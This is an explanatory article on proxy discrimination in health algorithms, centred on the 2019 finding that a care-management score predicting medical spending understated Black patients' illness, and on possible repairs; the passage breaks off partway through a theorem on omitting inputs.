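# Proxy discrimination in health algorithms: from spending as a measure of need to language-model triage

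## What a proxy is and how it can discriminate without using race

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. Hospitals and insurers depend on proxies because they have records of a patient's bills, diagnosis codes and appointments, but no record of much that they would like to know, such as how ill she is or how much regular visits from a nurse would help her. Proxy discrimination, in the loosest sense, occurs when a proxy also tracks membership of a legally protected group and people in that group lose out because of it. This can happen even if the system's developers never gave it anyone's race.

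### From patient records to a decision

A predictive health score is a number that estimates something about a patient's future from past records. Health systems use these scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illness extra nursing, appointments and coordination. The programmes are expensive and places are limited.

To build a score, a developer first collects *inputs*, such as age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, prescriptions and last year's bills. The developer also chooses a *target*, or label, which is the outcome the algorithm will be trained to predict. This outcome must already be on record for past patients. Training adjusts a formula until its output, computed from past patients' inputs, is as close as possible to what their records show happened next. The developer then runs the finished formula on current patients, and the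 health system picks a *threshold*. The health system offers a place to patients who score above it, or prompts their doctors to consider one.

If an algorithm is trained to predict next year's medical bills, its score is a forecast of those bills, even if the doctor's screen labels it "risk" or "need".

### Where the proxy sits

The kind of proxy most people think of first is an input that stands in for the protected attribute itself. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) give the standard example of a postcode, which can stand for ethnicity in a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods.

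A proxy can also be the target that a model predicts, standing in for what the user of the score cares about. Label bias is the systematic error that arises when the target differs from what the user cares about and the difference varies by group. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise, the usual advice to feed the model more data still holds. That advice can fail when the error is systematic. Their main examples are arrests as a proxy for crimes committed and medical spending as a proxy for medical need.

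Diagnoses have the same weakness. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) uses survey data on whether people have been diagnosed with diabetes. Someone who seldom sees a doctor can have the disease and answer no. If people in one group see doctors less, a model trained on those answers will understate that group's risk. Hospital readmission is another doubtful target. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four models that predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, and had concerns about the target in all four. Readmission measures use of health care, which depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and what the local hospital can offer, as well as on how ill the patient is.

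Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say this mechanism is distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. It is harder to detect partly because developers normally check a model by comparing its predictions with the target, which does not reveal whether the target was badly chosen.

The last place a proxy can enter is the goal that the decision serves. A care-management programme exists to help people, so the ideal score would rank patients by how much the programme would help each of them. Ordinary records do not show this, because it depends on comparing what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme. Health systems therefore use need as a proxy for benefit. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues point out in *Dissecting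 racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The assumption may well be wrong for a patient whose illness is so advanced that extra appointments change little. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises organisations to write down the ideal target before they look at any data, which at least makes such assumptions explicit.

Much of the technical writing on proxy discrimination covers only an algorithm's inputs. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, describes a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but has records only of who got caught. Tschantz grants that one could call using those records "proxying" but treats it as a different subject. That subject is hard to ignore in health care because it includes the best-known case, the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The problem there was the algorithm's target, which used spending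 as a measure of need.

### Why deleting race does not help much

Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person worse because of a protected attribute. Older formulas for estimating kidney function used race explicitly as an input and returned a healthier-looking result for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same blood test result, age and sex.

Indirect discrimination, which US law calls disparate impact, occurs when a facially neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The rule need not use the protected trait as an input. For example, a clinic that takes bookings only by telephone applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule disadvantages deaf patients. Whether the clinic has sufficient justification is then open to legal argument.

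A neutral-looking rule can still be direct discrimination if someone chooses it in order to discriminate. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, describe redlining, in which American banks and insurers refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods after the law barred them from considering race. These firms chose neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A developer who trains a model on thousands of variables usually has no such intent, but the model can have much the same effect.

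Deleting the race column is a precaution that computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. Few of them defend it, because other data already contain the deleted information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call this problem "redundant encodings". A 2009 study found that the share of a Facebook user's friends who identified as gay men correlated strongly with that user's own sexual orientation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a first name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a browsing history, even when no single page does.

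When groups differ on the target, a model can become more accurate by using inputs correlated with group membership. Weerts and colleagues write that if the target is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. Prince and Schwarcz describe what happens when a law forbids insurers to use genetic test results. Family history then becomes useful to the model, and if that is removed too, the model can still draw on television habits, purchases and location.

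It is hard to say where to stop if one also deletes the inputs that correlate with race. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, shows that a standard correlation check can easily miss a proxy. For example, a yes-or-no field might read "yes" for a few members of a group and "no" for everyone else. The field correlates only weakly with group membership, yet every "yes" identifies a member. Sharma's test therefore looks for the single value or range of an input that reveals the most about group membership.

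A fixed percentage cut-off would let through most proxies for small minorities. Suppose a reviewer flags any value at which 95% of the people belong to the group. If the group is half the population, the reviewer flags a value once it is 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. If the group is 3% of the population, the value has to be about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence and lets the percentage vary with the size of the group.

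Deleting variables that reveal group membership can also remove useful information, because these variables are often relevant to the decision, as Barocas and Selbst noted. A diagnosis of sickle cell disease, for example, is informative about both a patient's ancestry and the care she needs. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) go further in *Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that blinding an algorithm to race is misleading and may do harm. In their college admissions example, including race could make the outcome both more equitable and more efficient. Their advice, which assumes that the target is worth predicting, is to predict it as accurately as possible and then address fairness when using the predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups.

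An input's correlation with a protected attribute also doesn't establish discrimination. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy *capacity*, how well one could reconstruct the attribute from an input, from proxy *use*, how much the input actually drives the predictions. A photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, for example, but determining whether a face recognition system uses that information to anyone's disadvantage requires examining the system's outputs.

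### Narrow and broad definitions

Writers disagree about what else the term "proxy discrimination" should require. Prince and Schwarcz use a demanding definition, under which a neutral practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from that harm. This is the case when someone intends the harm, or when the practice predicts what the firm wants to know *because* it correlates with group membership.

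Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. To test what membership is a proxy for, one adds the suspected attribute to the model and checks whether membership still predicts claims. If it probably stops doing so once the model includes each applicant's genetic predisposition, the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Adding race instead would leave membership as predictive as before, provided that factors such as income and access to care explain any difference in life expectancy between Black and other applicants. Black applicants still pay more, but Prince and Schwarcz treat this by-product as ordinary disparate impact.

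Whether better data would prevent proxy discrimination depends on why the forbidden attribute is predictive. The gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so it remains predictive whatever other variables are added, and a model without it will keep relying on substitutes such as visits to a support group's website. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully, so data from a device that records sudden braking could replace sex as a predictor. An employer who needs tall workers but has no record of height may end up with a model that infers sex from viewing habits. Adding applicants' height to the data would make that inference unnecessary.

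Broader definitions do not require that a variable be predictive because of its link with the protected group. Tschantz surveyed the literature and found that some definitions count any variable correlated with a protected attribute as a proxy, others also require that the model use it, and a US enforcement policy amounts to requiring a harmful effect as well. Tschantz concluded that there is no one clear definition, only a cluster of related concerns. Sharma reports a US Federal Reserve definition that is close to the narrow one, since it covers only inputs that predict the target solely through their link with the group. Sharma objects that this makes an input's status depend on the target. The same postcode could be a proxy in one model but not in another. This is inconvenient for a lender drawing up a list of banned variables, but useful for anyone trying to understand a health score,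 because it directs attention to the target.

Spending as a measure of need meets the broad definition because it is neutral on its face but disadvantages any group that gets less care than its illness warrants. It does not, in itself, meet the narrow definition. Health systems like spending data because insurers record every bill and sicker people generally cost more. Both reasons would hold even if every group had equal access to care. A shortfall in one group's spending is an error in the measure and does not make it more useful.

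### A forecast that is right for both groups

An error of this kind can hide behind a respectable test. Calibration by group asks whether patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever group they belong to. Write R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for "the average of". The score is calibrated if, at every value of R,

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

The formula does not specify Y, so whoever runs the test has to choose it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran the test with cost as Y and again with health as Y.

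An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. Patients in group A spend $2,000 a year on care for each chronic condition they have. Patients in group B spend $1,500 because the clinic is far away or a visit costs them a day's pay. Nobody's health or habits change from one year to the next. The score predicts next year's spending from last year's spending alone, so the forecast equals last year's figure. The programme admits patients whose forecast is $7,500 or more.

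| Chronic conditions | Forecast, group A | Admitted? | Forecast, group B | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | No | $4,500 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,000 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,500 | Yes |

A patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, but a patient in group B needs five. If each group had 100 patients in each row, group A would fill 200 places and group B 100, although the two groups are equally ill.

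If Y is spending, the score is perfectly calibrated. Patients with a score of $6,000 go on to cost $6,000 in either group. If Y is the number of conditions, the score is miscalibrated. At $6,000, the patient in A has three conditions and the patient in B has four, and at every other score B's patients also have a third more conditions than A's. Counting conditions may even understate this gap, because people who face barriers to care are also more likely to have illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

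Last year's spending already predicts next year's exactly, so better forecasting cannot close this gap. There is no race column to delete, and adding one would not change the forecast. Because past spending predicts future spending exactly without race, it also passes Prince and Schwarcz's test.

A small change to the example brings back the narrow kind of proxy discrimination. Spending is still the target, but the model's only input is now the number of conditions. If the groups are equally large at every count, the best available forecast is $1,750 per condition, and everyone gets in at five conditions. This forecast is too low for A and too high for B, but it treats equally ill patients alike. Then the developer adds a postcode that separates the groups. The forecasts become exact again, at $2,000 per condition in A's postcode and $1,500 in B's, and A's patients once more get in at four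 conditions while B's need five. The postcode predicts spending only because it reveals the group. Adding it improves the model on the developer's own measure, error in forecasting spending, but makes it worse at ranking patients by need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn of this pattern when a target carries label bias.

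## The 2019 care-management algorithm: spending used as a measure of need

Companies that sell health scores rarely let outsiders see how the scores work, so researchers who suspect bias usually have to guess at its cause from the outputs. For their October 2019 study in *Science*, however, Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its target and the scores it gave to real patients, along with records of those patients' later health and spending. They could therefore measure the disparity and trace it to its source.

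The paper does not name the algorithm. KFF Health News, summarising a report in the *Washington Post*, identified the seller as Optum, a large health services company. According to an earlier conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), this one algorithm affected the care of over 70 million people. The better-known figure of 200 million is an industry estimate for all commercial tools of this type.

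### The hospital and the score

The study covered all primary care patients in risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, a hospital pays part of the bill when its patients cost more than expected. The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white and no other race or ethnicity. Because the hospital scored its patients every year, the study analysed patient-years, with 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. The average age was 51, and 63% were women. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

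The algorithm scored patients by using their insurance claims from the past year to predict their total medical spending in the coming year. The claims data included each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions and a detailed breakdown of costs. The developers excluded race from the inputs.

The hospital applied two thresholds to the scores. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the care-management programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor some information from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

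### Sicker at the same score

If the score measured need, Black and white patients with the same score would be about equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or heart failure, in the year the score was meant to forecast. At the 97th percentile of scores, the cutoff at which the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients.

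A count of conditions doesn't distinguish mild from severe diabetes, so the researchers also looked at clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients'. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two or three months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using published trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in overall mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c. Black patients also had worse results for kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

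### Accurate about costs

The researchers then repeated the comparison using spending instead of health, and the disparity nearly vanished. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients cost 3 to 4% more than white patients with the same score, far less than the 26% gap in illness. The score was close to calibrated by group for cost but badly miscalibrated for health.

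Optum used this distinction in its defence. In an email to the magazine *Undark*, which Massive Science carried, a spokesperson wrote that the study "grossly mischaracterized a cost-prediction algorithm" because one health system had used it incorrectly. The company said that its tool models future costs and is not meant to help doctors make decisions about care. The cost figures support the first claim, that the tool models costs, because the score treated the two groups almost equally as a forecast of spending.

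Choosing patients for care management by expected cost was ordinary practice. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, which judged accuracy by how well each predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and it is reasonable to suppose that the patients with the largest future bills offer the most to save. But the evidence suggests that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Total cost combines all of this spending, so it was only a rough guide to whom the programme would help, even for a hospital that cared only about money.

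### How the gap arises

The mechanism also depends on the fact that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

A good forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients, as it did group B in the earlier invented example, and Black patients usually had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had one more condition on average. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that in these circumstances, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health."

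The algorithm could reproduce this pattern without data on race, because its inputs included each patient's past bills. The overall averages suggest the opposite pattern.

| Average per patient-year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Medical spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
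| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Percentile of the score | 50 | 52 |

Black patients cost $902 a year more than white patients because they were much sicker, but this was only 12% more spending for 58% more chronic conditions. Their scores were also slightly higher, and they accounted for 17.7% of patient-years above the 97th percentile, compared with 11.9% of all patient-years. An auditor who checked only whether Black patients were getting their share of places would have found them over-represented, and would have seen the shortfall only by comparing equally sick patients.

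Part of the $1,801 gap may have nothing to do with access to care, because the two groups had different illnesses and some are cheaper to treat than others. When Obermeyer and colleagues held constant the specific conditions each patient had, and not just their number, the gap fell by a little over a third, to $1,144. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much less the health system spent on Black patients than on similar white patients. It does not establish which group was getting the right amount of care, since white patients may have had some treatment they did not need.

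Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This is roughly what one would expect if they were getting planned care late or not at all, since dialysis treats kidneys that have already failed.

### Why spending was lower

The hospital's data show that the spending gap exists but not what caused it, so Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to offer two broad explanations.

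One explanation is poverty. Insurance does not pay for a day off work, a babysitter or a lift to the clinic, and people with less money may live further from good care or know less about when to seek it. If Black patients are poorer on average, these obstacles will lower their spending more than white patients' spending. Studies of other populations partly support this explanation. *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults* (Dean, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined a national sample of 7,062 people and found that the difference between Black and white spending depended on local conditions, including economic equity and access to insurance.

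Poverty is unlikely to explain all of the difference in spending, however. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* covers 780,443 Black and white adults in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After adjustment for demographic characteristics, annual spending was $620 lower on Black adults than on white adults. Adjusting for health as well reduced the gap to $413. People usually qualify for Medicaid because their income is low, so a difference in income between the two groups can hardly explain all of the remaining $413, although differences in where they live might explain some of it.

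The other channel is race itself, through its effect on interactions between patients and doctors. The best evidence for this is a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care that the doctor recommended. Because the assignment was random, the doctor's race very likely caused the difference. But the trial measured the use of preventive services, not total spending over a year, and it did not use this hospital's billing records.

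Other studies find that Black patients trust the health system less. Some researchers trace this to revelations about the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also found that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in how much pain they think the patients can tolerate. These findings make lower spending on Black patients plausible, but they don't measure how much lower it is.

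Nobody has measured how much of the $1,801 each of these causes accounts for. The argument against using spending as a target does not depend on that breakdown, because the score would misrank patients whichever cause was responsible. The breakdown would matter a great deal to a hospital that wanted to close the gap in care itself, since a transport scheme would not reduce mistrust.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

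The study's most widely quoted result is that fixing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These numbers come from a simulation that swaps patients across the threshold for automatic identification.

The simulation starts with everyone above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7% are Black. It compares the number of chronic conditions of a white patient above that threshold and a Black patient below it, and swaps the two if the Black patient has more. It repeats this with other pairs until the next white patient who would leave and the next Black patient who would enter are equally ill. At that point, 46.5% of those above the threshold are Black. Since about 3,000 patient-years lie above the threshold, about 860 places have moved from white patients to Black patients.

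In an invented example, a programme has five places and ten candidates. Four white patients, with 6, 5, 3 and 2 conditions, and one Black patient, with 2, are above the line. Two white patients, with 7 conditions and 1, and three Black patients, with 6, 4 and 3, are below it. The swaps begin with the healthiest white patient above the line and the sickest Black patient below it. The Black patient with 6 conditions replaces the white patient with 2, and then the Black patient with 4 replaces the white patient with 3. The next white patient has 5 conditions and the next Black patient has 3, so the swapping stops.

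| How patients get the five places | White patients' conditions | Black patients' conditions | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 2 | 20% |
| After the swaps | 6, 5 | 6, 4, 2 | 60% |
| Everyone ranked by conditions | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 4 | 40% |

The last row shows why an unbiased score would not produce the simulated share. The sickest candidate is a white patient with 7 conditions, but the simulation leaves her out because it only moves Black patients up. It also keeps the Black patient who got in with 2 conditions. A score that ranked everyone by illness would let the white patient in and remove the Black patient with 2 conditions, so the Black share would rise by less.

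A real program would also fall short of the simulated result. The simulation compares the conditions that patients turned out to have during the year, but a real score has to be set before the year begins. The swaps also require each patient's race, which the algorithm did not have. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions, again without race, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 17.7% under the original algorithm and 46.5% in the simulation.

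News coverage tended to miss this distinction. *Nature*'s report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gave 46.5% as the proportion of Black patients there would be "if the algorithm were unbiased". The paper's abstract also loosely describes patients above the automatic threshold as "receiving additional help". Those patients made up about 3% of patient-years, whereas the hospital enrolled 1.3%. The simulation is best read as a measure of how far apart the two groups were at the threshold, expressed in places above it instead of chronic conditions.

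Seriously ill White patients with low scores also appear in data modelled on the hospital's records. Those records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released artificial ones with similar statistical properties. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score in the artificial records into a forecast of how many chronic conditions each patient would have. Across all patients, the forecast averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36. They then sorted patients into groups with similar medical histories. In a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the forecast was too low by 0.78 conditions. This group accounted for about a third of all patient-years. In the four healthier groups, the forecast was too high. Among the sickest 3%, many of whom had kidney disease,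 the forecast was 4.3 conditions and the actual number was 7.7.

The score understated the illness of very sick people of both races, and Black patients were more likely to be very sick, which accounts for part of the racial gap. Patients with high blood pressure made up 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones. But even within this group, the forecast understated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients, so patients with similar medical histories did not receive equal treatment. Across the whole sample, the difference was 0.65.

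Spending can misstate other groups' needs too. When Modenesi and colleagues trained their own model on cost and converted its output in the same way, it overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The commercial score showed only a slight difference of that kind. The released records are artificial, so these numbers may not match the hospital's real patients exactly.

### Does the result hold beyond one hospital?

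All the main figures come from a single health system, where average spending was higher for Black patients than for white patients. By contrast, *Trends in Health Care Use Among Black and White Persons*, which draws on national surveys from 1963 to 2019, found higher spending per person on white people in every year, with a gap of $1,880 in 2014 to 2019. The surveys include people without insurance and people who seldom see a doctor, which probably explains much of the difference. The health system's dollar amounts are therefore not a reliable guide to spending in the country as a whole.

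Other data also show that spending understates Black patients' illness relative to white patients', which is the narrower finding that matters for the score. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports, from one of the national surveys, that among the tenth of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than white patients, and that models trained on the data reproduced the disparity. The Medicaid figures are consistent with this, and the manufacturer confirmed the pattern in its data on 3.7 million commercially insured patients.

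The near-perfect calibration for cost may be less general. When the Medicaid researchers grouped children and adults by estimated spending, actual spending was lower for Black enrollees than for white enrollees in nearly every group. Such estimates would be too high for Black patients relative to white ones, which would favour Black patients in a programme that selects by expected cost. The harm a spending target does to a group therefore depends partly on how accurately the model predicts that group's spending, and a less accurate model can do less harm.

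The programme could also have distorted the comparison by changing its patients' bills and health. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, looked for such an effect in the artificial records. They classified patients as high or low in spending and in number of chronic conditions. Of all patients with few conditions, 37% had high spending, compared with 64% of those in this group who were enrolled in the programme. Nurses who watch patients closely may also order more care for them, or the hospital may have enrolled people who were already expensive. The data cannot separate these explanations because the hospital did not choose patients at random.

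This is a problem for anyone who trains a new model on the same records, but it can hardly explain the racial gap, because only about 1% of patients were in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether the programme affected Black and white patients differently and found no sign that it did.

### Illness that nobody recorded

A more basic objection is that the measure of health, the count of chronic conditions, comes from diagnosis codes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that these codes exist mainly for billing and can misclassify patients. Like the diabetes survey answers discussed earlier, they also miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

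That error would probably make the study's result too small. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker, and outpatient clinics are where doctors usually find high blood pressure or early diabetes. Suppose Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of half an undiagnosed condition each, and white patients had none. The true gap would then be 1.5 conditions instead of 1. The spending gap would also be larger, because the researchers matched Black and white patients with the same number of recorded conditions, and the Black patients would really have been sicker.

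Black patients had nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients and over 50% more days in hospital, which gave staff there more chances to record their illnesses. Even a person with no regular doctor can leave hospital with several new diagnosis codes. These hospital diagnoses seem unlikely to make up fully for the missing outpatient visits, but the diagnosis records alone cannot settle the question. As Modenesi and colleagues observe, an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

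The clinical measurements are a partial answer, since a blood pressure reading does not depend on anyone having entered a code for hypertension. HbA1c, which gave the most alarming mortality figure, is less convincing because it tends to run higher in Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. *Can HbA1c Alone Be Safely Used to Guide Insulin Therapy* cites differences of 0.2 to 2 percentage points, depending on the methods used. *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States* includes a study that found a difference of 0.19 points among people whose glucose tolerance tests showed no diabetes. *The Sickle Effect* describes a study of people with impaired glucose tolerance in which the adjusted averages were 6.18% for Black participants and 5.78% for white participants.

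If offsets of 0.2 to 0.4 points applied at this hospital, they would account for between a third and two thirds of the 0.6-point gap. Black patients' diabetes could still be worse at the same score, but the 30% difference in mortality would be an overestimate. The gap may also partly reflect who gets tested, because doctors order HbA1c tests mostly for people they suspect of having diabetes. If they tested Black patients only once the disease was further along, the average result would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

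Cholesterol adds little either way, as the average level of LDL, the harmful kind, was 103.4 mg/dl for white patients and 103.0 for Black patients across the whole sample. Blood pressure is the strongest of the measurements because clinics take it at most visits, whether or not they suspect a problem, although patients who never came in have no reading. At the same risk score, a larger proportion of Black patients' visits produced a systolic reading of 140 or more.

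## Repairing the score: a new target, fewer inputs, or predicted benefit

The care-management score was flawed because its target was total spending, so the obvious repair is to keep the data and the training method but predict something else. Where nobody has recorded a better target, a developer can leave out the inputs that help the model distinguish well-served patients from badly served ones. A more ambitious repair is to estimate how much the programme would help each patient instead of estimating need. The evidence for these repairs varies widely in quality, and they don't all favour the same patients.

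### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's records to train three new models that differed only in their target. The first predicted a patient's total cost in the coming year, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. None used race as an input. The researchers trained each model on a random two thirds of the data, then looked at the patients in the other third whose scores were in the top 3%.

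| Target | Top group's share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to active conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, and that group was also sicker. But the hospital would be somewhat less able to find expensive patients, with the top group accounting for 4.4 percentage points less of total spending. Obermeyer and colleagues regard the models' performance as similar, and the loss is modest compared with the change in who gets in. Still, it is about a quarter of the spending that the total-cost model would have found, which an insurer may not consider small.

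But care management mainly prevents emergencies. The conditions model did almost as well on avoidable costs as the total-cost model, and the avoidable-cost model did better than both. So even a hospital that cared only about saving money had little reason to predict total cost.

The new total-cost model had a lower Black share (14.1%) than the commercial score (17.7%), although both predict total cost. The company had trained its algorithm on national data, whereas the researchers trained theirs on this hospital's patients. By fitting local spending more closely, the new model probably reproduced more of the local shortfall in spending on Black patients. If so, a hospital could worsen the disparity by asking its supplier to tune a cost score to local data.

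The conditions model's 26.7% is far below the 46.5% in the earlier swap simulation, which used each patient's race and actual conditions and moved only Black patients up. But 26.7% is still higher than Black patients' share of patient-years (11.9%) and their share of all active conditions (about 18%, going by the averages for each group).

Both alternative targets also have label bias. Avoidable cost depends on patients going to hospital, and a count of conditions depends on a doctor having diagnosed them. The count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that health has no single correct measure, and that developers face a confusingly large choice of targets, each with drawbacks.

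*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a tool meant to automate part of that choice. It trains an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them, on larger and larger samples of one group's records. It tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls and uses that curve to estimate how many patients the model would need to learn the group's patterns. If the model would need very different numbers of Black and white patients whom a target labels "high risk", the two groups are probably different kinds of patient, and the label may not mean the same thing for both.

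Gulamali and colleagues tried the tool on the three targets from the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. With total cost as the target, the difference between Black and white high-risk patients was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, meaning one group would need about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. With active chronic conditions as the target, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed on every target, but the difference was smallest for chronic conditions.

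The tool needed only a small sample, which is useful, but the researchers already knew which answer it ought to give. It also measures only how similar the two groups are, not their need. A target could look the same in both groups and be irrelevant to the programme, or could miss the same illnesses in both. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot identify the underlying cause of a difference. The tool is best suited to screening a short list of targets that people who know the programme have already drawn up.

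### The manufacturer's own test

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

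The manufacturer's confirmation is more persuasive because the company had good reason to hope its replication would give a different result. The repair is harder to interpret, because the excess is a sum over the whole dataset and does not give the gap for a typical Black patient near a programme's threshold, where it matters most. The index also still included cost, which may be why some of the gap remained, and the disparity was again measured by counting recorded conditions. Still, the test shows that a large company could remove most of the measured disparity with the data and software it already had.

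### Whether doctors corrected the score

Optum replied to the study in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces from a 2019 news report. The company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It did not point to a better target, but said that the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. This is a reasonable point about how hospitals use such scores. Doctors at the hospital in the study did have a say in who joined the programme, so Obermeyer and colleagues could check how much the doctors changed the selection.

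Patients in the programme accounted for 1.3% of patient-years, and 19.2% of them were Black. The researchers compared this group with groups of the same size that the hospital might have enrolled under other rules. In one simulation, they divided patients into bands by score, kept the number of places in each band the same, and filled those places at random.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active conditions |
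|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score band | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted conditions within each score band | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Doctors raised the Black share of enrolled patients by less than one percentage point over random selection, a difference that chance could easily produce. The patients they enrolled also had no more conditions than a random draw. Doctors may have considered things that a count of conditions leaves out, such as whether a patient wanted the help. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, including which practice a patient attended, so the comparison doesn't test medical judgement alone. But it gives little reason to think that a doctor's review will correct a biased score.

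The same simulations suggest a repair for a hospital that cannot replace its supplier's score. If staff kept the existing score bands but picked the patients with the most predicted conditions in each band, the Black share would reach 26.9%, and the programme would cover nearly twice as much illness as with random selection.

### Leaving inputs out

Many organisations have no good record of need and will keep predicting spending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined whether a model that predicts spending can identify need better with less information, and proved a theorem that gives the exact trade-off.

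Write Y for the outcome that matters, such as need, and Y′ for the proxy on which the developer trains the model, such as spending. X stands for the inputs that the developer will keep in any case, and Z for the ones in doubt. The short forecast uses only X, and the long forecast uses everything:

S = E[Y′ | X]

L = E[Y′ | X, Z]

The theorem compares their average squared errors as estimates of need:

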